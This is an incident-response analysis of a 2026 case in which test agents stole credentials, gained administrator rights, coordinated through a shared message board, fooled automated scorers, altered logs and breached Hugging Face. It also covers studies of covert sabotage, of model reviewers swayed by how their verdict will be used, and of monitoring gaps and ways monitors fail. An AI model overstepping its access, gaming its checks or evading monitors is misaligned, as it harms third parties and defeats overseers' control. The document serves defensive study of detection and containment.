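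These counts do not rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the possibility of a test affected its behavior.

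The same study gives a reason to doubt a two-person rule in which the second "person" is a model. The researchers asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when the prompt said that developers would use the label to train the refusal away, and in 3.3% when the prompt reversed the consequence. A stricter definition of compliance largely fixed the problem for Opus 4.8, and the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Still, a reviewer isn't an independent check if its verdict depends on how that verdict will be used.

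### Whether intent matters to a responder

Intent probably matters little in the first hour. Responders need to stop the agent, preserve the records and protect the systems it can reach, whatever it is trying to do. Intent matters more when somebody has to decide whether to restart the model.

Lynch and colleagues argue that an agent that makes an ordinary mistake needs different safeguards from one that understands it is in conflict with its operator and goes ahead anyway. Clearer instructions may correct a misunderstanding, but they would probably have done little in July, because Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent refused to take part because it recognised malicious activity. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials.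 A third noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

"Negligent insider" is too mild for conduct like this, and "malicious insider" suggests a wish to do harm that neither investigation found. Three harder cases show why the right diagnosis matters.

Suppose first that an agent misbehaves because it read instructions that an outsider hid in a document. This most resembles a compromised account. Responders can remove the text, look for its author and perhaps keep using the model behind better filters. Something similar happened on the message board, where agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. But these assignments came from other agents in OpenAI's own tests.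 Deleting the board would have removed the messages without stopping the agents that wrote them.

If the agent is cheating on a task, as most of the July agents apparently were, fixing the task and the scoring removes the immediate incentive. Responders also need to ask whether training rewarded similar conduct, because if it did, the model may cheat again on another task it can't do.

The worst case is an agent that conceals a lasting aim. It would carry the aim from task to task, so repairing one test would not remove it, and responders would have to suspect every system the agent had worked on. The agent might also behave well while responders were watching. During a single incident, its conduct could look exactly like cheating.

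One clue is whom the agent tries to deceive. In July, agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and fooling the scorer, but only rarely and weakly about evading humans. In one of the clearest examples of trying to evade humans, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This favours cheating as the explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

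Responders will seldom have that evidence when they need it, so it seems safer to keep the model stopped until they can rule out a lasting aim with some confidence. This may interrupt all the model's other work, but restarting a model that does have a lasting aim can do more harm. In early July, OpenAI repaired the repository and resumed testing the next day. That would have been sensible if the software flaw had been the only cause, but the impossible tasks and the models' training also contributed, and within a week agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

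### How two investigations met

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an openly available one without restrictions. In both cases it assumed an attacker, and it did not list a developer's own test as a possibility.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research infrastructure. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym within hours but had no sign that it was connected to Hugging Face.

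OpenAI discovered its connection to Hugging Face's incident during the clean-up. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside account that agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out the exchange as a favourite detail because OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking for help with what it thought was a separate problem.

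The decisive evidence was matching credentials, a network name and a shared account. Responders have compared these kinds of traces for years, and they worked just as well on AI agents, without anyone having to analyse a model. But the match required both organisations' records. On its own, OpenAI's repository address in Hugging Face's logs could have meant that OpenAI was the source, or that it was another victim whose systems the attacker was using. Hugging Face's credentials in OpenAI's files could have come from an old leak.

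OpenAI recognised the agents as its own seven days after Hugging Face locked them out. During that week, the agents carried out their most serious compromise of OpenAI's systems. The two companies were already in contact by 17 July. If they had compared technical traces that day, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop the tests two days before that compromise.

### Decisions without attribution

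RAND, a US research organisation, has explored how governments might act during such a gap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different groups. Participants, who included policy analysts and current and former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

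The two-hour exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Participants found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against a country while asking for its help is close to impossible, so every group wanted faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. Participants also wanted a way to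 tell whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or accidental.

They did identify some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Four discussions of an invented crisis can't show that such steps would work, but the experienced people taking part ran into the same division that appeared in July, between protective measures that can start at once and others that depend on knowing the source.

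Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July was one of the measures that can start at once, and it worked even though the company did not yet know whose agents it was locking out. Stopping the tests themselves required knowing that OpenAI was running them.

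## Detecting misconduct by a system that has legitimate access

Only OpenAI could stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. Better detection would have helped only if those signs were too faint to notice or nobody was looking for them.

Security teams look for two kinds of evidence. An indicator of compromise is a fixed trace that is either in the logs or not, so a computer can search millions of entries for it. A behavioural indicator is a pattern of conduct, such as an account suddenly reading hundreds of passwords it never needed before, and a person or program has to judge whether it has an innocent explanation.

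In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes attackers when defenders learn to detect them. Bianco called the ranking the "pyramid of pain". From the bottom up, its levels are:

1. file fingerprints
2. network addresses
3. domain names
4. traces that tools leave on machines and networks
5. the tools themselves
6. the attackers' methods

Attackers can change a file's fingerprint by altering one character, and can rent a new network address in minutes, but learning a new way of working may take them months. Defenders should therefore put most of their effort into indicators that describe behaviour.

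The ranking depends on new tools and methods being hard to develop. An AI agent needs much less effort to develop them, since it can write a tool in minutes and try many variations. For instance, a rule that looked for the notes agents left in files in May would have missed July's message board, which used folder names. The broader pattern changed much less. Agents looked for credentials, used them to gain access, and then looked for more.

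Legitimate access also makes the fixed indicators at the bottom of the pyramid less useful. These indicators usually come from an earlier victim, and a newly trained model has no earlier victims. It brings no malicious file, works from the operator's own network addresses and logs in with credentials the operator issued. The earliest file that OpenAI knows its agents wrote to the package repository dates from 20 April, about three weeks before the first message. Such a file probably looked harmless. The agents also shared a login, so it could not show which of them had done what.

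The agents left many fixed indicators once they exceeded their access. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts within 25 minutes of gaining control of the repository, and an unexplained administrator account is a standard sign of compromise. Fixed indicators still help establish how far an incident has spread, but defenders can't rely on them for the first warning when the suspect already has a login.

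### The signals OpenAI had

The internal team that noticed trouble around 26 May had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about either. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research job used exposed Hugging Face logins to set up a relay on that company's site, and it is unclear whether the team saw this too. Although the team had seen the board in May, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it in early July or understand why messages between agents mattered.

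The alert of 27 June came a day after agents had made themselves administrators. Responders traced it to ExploitGym without much difficulty and found the message board, but the on-call staff misjudged what the alert meant and let the test continue.

The ExploitGym task allowed agents to use only one specified vulnerability, so scanning OpenAI's research network was plainly outside it. Responders could have compared the alert with the task's written limits instead of asking whether the activity looked like hacking. Checking an agent's actions against its instructions is often easier than deciding what is normal for an agent, and it doesn't require knowing the agent's motives.

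The next signal came when the repository crashed late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised account, scripts that could run commands and altered settings, and correctly concluded that something had gained administrator-level control. They reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. They understood the damage to the server but did not realise that the models might look for another flaw. They were also lucky to have found the damage at all, since agents had controlled the repository for eight days before it crashed.

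OpenAI's account describes no further alert until 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. Here the signal does seem to have been missing, at least from any system that would have notified a person.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool detected unusual requests to the access-control systems from accounts associated with the package repository. The requests probably stood out because a package repository has a narrow function. This time responders stopped the tests, which didn't require knowing about the connection with Hugging Face.

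Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. The failure to act is the more important criticism of the period before 8 July, because staff had found the board twice by then. More sensitive tools would have given staff more alerts, but not a rule for deciding when to stop a test.

### The case that existing rules are enough

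Security analysts have good reason to doubt that AI agents need a new kind of detection. Elastic, a company that sells security software, compared public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion with the detection rules it already ships. It found existing rules for behaviour at several stages:

- a program that processes data starts running unexpected commands
- a process collects passwords or keys
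- somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a machine contacts an unfamiliar destination

None of these rules depends on recognising the attacker. Elastic warns that the agents' relay points kept moving between ordinary public services, so a list of bad addresses would soon have been out of date. It also advises customers to keep the rules on for approved AI agents rather than trust everything they do. This is good advice for an operator whose own model might misbehave, because exempting approved agents would turn off alerts for the model the operator needs to monitor.

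Hugging Face's experience supports part of this case. An AI system that sorted security alerts first connected the signs of the attack. Hugging Face's responders also noticed habits that seemed unlike a careful human intruder's. The attacking agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left the names of benchmarks in their searches. Elastic recommends treating such habits only as supporting evidence. They could easily disappear in a better model.

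Elastic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and it built its comparison after others had explained the attack. Its demonstration replayed the intrusion with mock data. Elastic doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried, or agents designed to evade its rules. Even if a rule had matched, an analyst might have missed its alert among thousands of others.

Still, Elastic's argument is strong when agents probe a network or misuse an account, as in the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, or enter a system where they have no right to be, as at Hugging Face. It is much weaker for the May notes, because no one could tell that anything was wrong without reading them or the agents' reasoning.

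### Seven indicators of loss of control

Another approach starts from the model's conduct instead of the network's. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied a warning method from the intelligence community to AI systems. They published their framework in February, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion. It distinguishes an indicator, behaviour that could signal a loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

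The table lists their seven indicators and compares each with what investigators later learned about the July agents. The comparison is not part of their framework.

| Indicator | What it covers | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Some hid cheating from the scorer, but there was little sign of a lasting hidden aim |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Coordinated through the message board |
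| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Aimed mostly at the automated scorer |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear case, and some agents volunteered to ruin their own runs |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits | Used stolen credentials and gained administrator rights |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that succeeded in training but causes harm elsewhere | Plausible, since training had rewarded some similar probing |
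| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment over repeated deployments | Not a deployment, though probing increased during one training run |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest of these to set an alarm for, because software can detect when an agent uses a credential nobody issued to it. Scheming and goal misgeneralisation are explanations of conduct, and a responder may need days of investigation to choose between them, which is too long to delay an alarm.

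Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production (real use) or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across production systems. The description of level 4 includes widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrections don't work.

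The July incident is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it damaged another company's production systems and arguably involved at least three indicators. It reached level 4 if meeting any one of that level's conditions is enough, but not if all of them are required.

A responder couldn't use such a level to decide whether to stop a particular run. The levels are better suited to helping leaders and policymakers decide how much protection they need. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also intend them partly to help technical staff and executives agree on a response in advance. Such an agreement could have helped in May and June. If OpenAI's leaders had already agreed that unauthorised coordination between agents was a warning sign, staff would have had a reason to report the message board and a way to explain why it mattered.

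### Reading the agents' reasoning

Security logs record what an agent did but rarely why. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system, often another AI model, reviews an agent's reasoning text and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security.

The agents' reasoning in July was often very frank. When one agent found the message board, its reasoning included "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", as quoted by Wijk and colleagues. Even a simple monitor reading that reasoning could notice the discovery, whereas a log might show only an authorised login listing some folders.

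Before the incident, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents and not in research runs. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. Under its new escalation protocol, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

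The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. The breach began before dawn (UTC) on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July at the latest. That would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face if staff had stopped the tests promptly. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when the page would have come, so it may have been too late to protect Modal's customer, whose application the agents had broken into on 9 July.

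But OpenAI was judging a monitor against an incident it had already studied, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour in old records. A monitor improved this way ought to catch the July agents. Catching misconduct that nobody has described yet would be a harder test. OpenAI also gives no count of the false alarms the monitor would have raised during the same days. And a page only brings the matter to a person's attention, which the alert of 27 June had already done.

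OpenAI makes similar claims about its production safeguards, which it had left out of the tests. It says the filters it uses to block dangerous cyber work would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But agents in ExploitGym are supposed to build attacks, so the filters would flag the assigned work along with the misconduct. That could stop the test, though a responder couldn't use the flags to identify which agents broke the rules.

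The evidence for OpenAI's automatic reviewer is more useful because the reviewer had to judge individual actions, which is closer to what a responder needs. The reviewer is a second model that examines actions needing special permission before they happen, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

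Replaying old records tests whether a reviewer can recognise known bad actions. Even with better records, it can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. The July agents acted without this reviewer in place. If it had blocked them, some might have given up and others might have tried a different route, perhaps one the reviewer would have missed.

Reasoning text can also be hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what parts of it meant, and their automated classifier of the agents' messages often confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs. Some agents altered records of their own actions, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. An operator should also keep ordinary security logs where the agents can't reach them and compare those logs with the reasoning.

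### Rare misconduct and false alarms

An operator that watches tens of thousands of agents can get more false alarms than correct detections, even with a fairly good monitor. In an invented example, an operator runs 50,000 agents and 100 of them cross a boundary. If its monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 agents correctly and 499 wrongly.

The monitor raises 90 true alerts and misses ten misbehaving agents. It also flags 1% of the 49,900 innocent runs, which adds 499 false alerts. Only about 15% of the 589 alerts are true. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the staff need almost 295 hours to check them all.

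Raising the catch rate to 99% would hardly change this, since only about 17% of alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 50 false alerts, and 64% of all alerts would be real. The rarity of misconduct matters just as much. If only ten agents crossed a boundary, the original monitor would produce nine true alerts and about 500 false ones. An analyst could then dismiss every alert and be right more than 98% of the time, so dismissing them might easily become a habit.

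The July incident was easier to detect than this calculation suggests, because the message board linked many instances of the agents' misconduct. If responders had followed one true alert to the board and understood what they saw there, they could have found many other instances without a separate alert for each. Operators can use such links by grouping alerts that involve the same server, credential or message and checking those groups first.

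Defenders can also create signals that have very few innocent explanations. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires, which can include a fake credential that no task requires. An agent's use of such a credential is close to a fixed indicator of misconduct, even if the agent's own login is valid. In a hacking test, though, some agents may touch a decoy because they are exploring, so the task's limits have to be clear.

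Anthropic had to search for rare misconduct on a much larger scale. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three incidents it disclosed in July but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident in that set, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January.

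It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found the known cases again, which is some evidence that the method works, but there were only four, and all came from tests built by the same partner. No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends heavily on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. That calls for caution, because in experiments by Lynch and colleagues, a Claude model's verdict changed depending on how it was told the verdict would be used. Responders to a live incident may also have only hours, rather than the weeks a company can spend searching old records.

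### What the monitors cover

A monitor also can't detect misconduct in activity it never receives. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

In the example above, this level of coverage would reduce the number of agents caught from 90 to between 68 and 85, assuming misconduct was spread evenly. It may not be, and average coverage could look reassuring even if the riskiest work was unmonitored. The July agents, for example, were doing research, which OpenAI's reasoning monitors had mostly not covered.

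Companies may not quickly notice gaps in their monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological risks. That gap did not concern misaligned agents, but it shows why an operator should regularly test whether its monitors are running, since a lack of alerts can mean either that a monitor has nothing to report or that it has stopped working.

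Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models inside the company. It describes automated reviews of internal use after the fact and measures that block actions before they happen. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these may be stronger than it believes.

METR examined that part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods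 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve, unless Anthropic's ability to detect misconduct improves with them.

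## Containing a model that runs in many places

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine hosting the package repository and created another administrator account. Containment came too late to prevent most of that day's damage.

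Security teams usually start containment by isolating hosts.

### What isolating a host achieves

Ordinary malware runs on a particular machine, and a criminal usually controls it remotely. When an incident responder disconnects the machine, the malware can no longer receive commands, send out stolen data or spread to other machines.

An agent's commands run in a sandbox, but the model that produces them runs on other servers, which may be serving thousands of other agents at the same time. Cutting off the sandbox stops the agent's work there but leaves the model running, and the operator's software may start a new agent on the same task.

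OpenAI tried host isolation first. On 5 July it took the repository offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement repository came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the requests agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. But tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the replacement came online.

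Isolation had stopped the old server from doing any more harm. It couldn't stop new agents from attacking the replacement.

### What has to be stopped

When the threat is a model, an operator has at least six things to find and stop.

| What to stop | Why isolating one machine can miss it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Other copies run elsewhere, and new ones can start | Stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones |
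| Credentials | A stolen or forged login works from any machine that can reach the service | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials |
| Shared storage | Notes, keys and code remain after an agent's run ends | Disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, then removed the package repository from the research sandboxes |
| Saved checkpoints | Anyone with access can start the model again | Locked the weights and moved the checkpoints to restricted storage |
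| Derived models | They may have inherited the same conduct under another name | Stopped training and running them |
| Outside accounts | They sit on machines the operator doesn't control | Preserved the files in the account agents had used for storage, and arranged their removal |

The first steps would be familiar to any incident responder. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted the accounts and ended six pods (small units of running software) that agents had created. They disabled the 311 repositories (storage areas). The same day, they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. They had also begun to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

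The later steps have no real counterpart in a ransomware case. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work using the main research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI doesn't report that this last checkpoint did anything wrong, but it was still available six days after the shutdown seemed complete. Responders who search by following suspicious activity would tend to find a little-used copy last, so they need a list of every saved copy, who can start it and which models derive from it. This list is much easier to keep during training than to reconstruct in an emergency.

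The list may also have to extend beyond the company. In *Deployment Corrections*, a proposed response framework for advanced AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers to plan for partner companies that hold a model's weights and for providers of the computers it runs on.

### Material that outlives the agent

Some of an agent's work continues after its run ends. Wijk and colleagues found that agents set tripwires to send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their tasks and stopped running. The agents' containers also sometimes reset. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, where the agent could read them again.

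The stolen signing key did more damage. The repository signs each credential it issues and accepts any credential with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore create new administrator credentials at will, so deleting a forged account achieves little until the operator replaces the key.

After stealing the key on 13 July, agents left it in a part of the repository that other agents could read without logging in, along with material for decrypting it and code for forging credentials. That is why a different model could regain administrator access on 19 July without finding a new flaw or keeping a hidden program running on the server. At the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said more generally that a model that opens a door can leave it open for others, according to *Black Hat* (2026) by IANS, a security research and advisory firm.

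Shutting down the first model on 13 July would not have been enough, because the second could still have found the key. On 6 July OpenAI had cleaned the repository but left the model in use. An operator has to stop the model and also remove whatever it left behind. Investigators will want the leftover material as evidence, so responders should copy it to somewhere no agent can reach before deleting the original.

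### Did OpenAI break an old rule?

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer thinks the failure in early July was ordinary. In *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin written before OpenAI published its technical report, Ottenheimer argues that OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the repository but left the agents able to write to it. The agents then recreated their message board within days. Ottenheimer calls the rebuild eradication without removing the root cause, "the one thing every incident response framework says not to do". If Ottenheimer is right, OpenAI ignored incident response doctrine in July, so the failure isn't evidence that the doctrine itself fails.

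The older guidance supports the principle. Cichonski and colleagues tell handlers to identify and fix every vulnerability an attacker exploited, and warn that attackers often return to a system they have broken into or attack other systems in the same organisation in a similar way.

OpenAI's later account supports the point about write access. Agents created the new board's folders without logging in, so removing the shared login did not affect that board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearing of the first board as a side effect of the rebuild. Nobody in charge of the response had set out to stop the agents from communicating.

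Ottenheimer left open whether the route to the internet had survived too. It partly had. OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew agents had used to become administrators and had restricted their requests, so "wipe and rebuild" understates what it did. The agents got out through a separate flaw that nobody had known about, but they used the same general method as in May: they made the repository fetch outside pages for them. The repository still had its own internet connection, and agents could still send it requests. Removing either the connection or the agents' access to the repository would have closed this route, whatever flaws remained. OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from the repository on 20 July.

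Other practitioners are harsher. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the firm's experts, who calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring after learning that agents were attacking the repository. The next alert OpenAI describes came two weeks later.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue also went against old advice. Cichonski and colleagues warn that leaving a known compromise in place is dangerous, and that an organisation may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system against others. OpenAI's staff left agents running that they knew were misusing the repository, although they weren't deliberately watching an intruder.

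*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI wrongly treats its problem as mostly prosaic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Ottenheimer better explains the events of 5 to 7 July. A team that regarded the agents as intruders would have kept them out until it understood how they had got in, as any incident response guide advises. But the guides don't explain that this intruder is a set of weights, or that restarting the tests lets it back in. They also don't list checkpoints and derived models among the things to stop, so OpenAI had to work that out in late July.

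Even following the old rule might not have been enough. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in one piece of software within weeks, and they might have found a way around a better repair.

### The cost of switching a model off

The main research model was unusually easy to switch off because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it and the company never meant to release it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

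Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the wider response brought "great cost and delays" to the company's most advanced research. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

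GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder case, because it had taken part in the attack and was also available to customers. OpenAI reports no interruption to its products. Keeping Sol available seems defensible, since customers used it with filters and instructions that the tests had lacked. The choice would have been much harder if Sol had done most of the damage, or had behaved the same way with those safeguards in place.

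O'Brien and colleagues expect such choices to become harder as more people build on a model. A sudden shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries people could die. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. An earlier model is a poor fallback if it may share the fault, so in one of their invented scenarios the company refuses to bring back its older models until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

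The security team may depend on the suspect model. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM 5.2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

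If a company's alerts, log searches and incident notes all pass through one model, its responders might hesitate to stop that model because they would lose much of their view of the incident. They would do better to have a second model from another developer ready, preferably on separate machines, and to practise the most urgent steps without any model.

### Who may give the order

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff paged about the most severe alerts from its monitors should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, an alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. That alert came from a security tool, and the rule covers only the monitors, but the same default would make sense for both.

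Thirty minutes may still be too long, since the agents on 26 June took only 25 minutes to create two administrator accounts. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where a person would be too slow to prevent irreversible harm, such as someone copying a model's weights out of the company. They also want people to be able to act when no preset threshold applies. One of their examples is the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. In one of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

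False alarms limit how much containment an operator can automate. In the earlier example of 50,000 agents, an automatic stop would interrupt more than five harmless runs for every harmful one. An operator could probably tolerate that if each alarm paused one run, but not if each alarm withdrew the model from every customer. So it makes sense to let many people and some software order narrow stops, and to let fewer people order a full shutdown. At least one person who can order a full shutdown should always be on duty.

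### Partial restrictions and full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction that a developer can prepare:

- block some users, or admit only approved ones
- limit how often people can use the model
- remove capabilities or features
- forbid certain uses or tools
- shut the model down

The list is largely meant for released models, and much of it concerns customers who misuse them. Blocking a customer doesn't stop a model that is misbehaving on its own. Limits on tools and autonomy are more useful, because a model that can only answer questions can't scan a network or use a stolen login. After the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

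Some companies now sell controls that work at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the customer manages, but the July agents also used strangers' logins and forged ones, which a product like this would have trouble blocking.

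Exemptions are a weak point in any partial restriction because a misbehaving model can continue to misbehave when serving exempted customers. In the fictional hijacking scenario, an automatic limit first cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, but about 15% of those customers' requests still get unrelated answers, and the harm stops only with a full shutdown.

A partial restriction is reasonable when responders know which ability the harm depends on and can remove it with a control the model can't alter. By 19 July OpenAI couldn't be confident it had such a control, because agents had administrator rights over some of the systems meant to confine them. A full stop is safer then, at least until responders know what the agents control.

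These choices are hard to make well under pressure. Cichonski and colleagues recommend a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident, with written criteria that include a measure's effect on services and how long it will last. For agents, IANS similarly advises defining which conduct counts as an incident, deciding beforehand how to isolate the agent, and investigating before restoring its access.

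### Where isolation still works

Isolation can work well when the model runs only on hardware its operator controls. The July agents acted on machines across the internet, but OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights, and OpenAI still had access to the models producing the commands. Agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, but it would have received no new ones once no agent was writing them.

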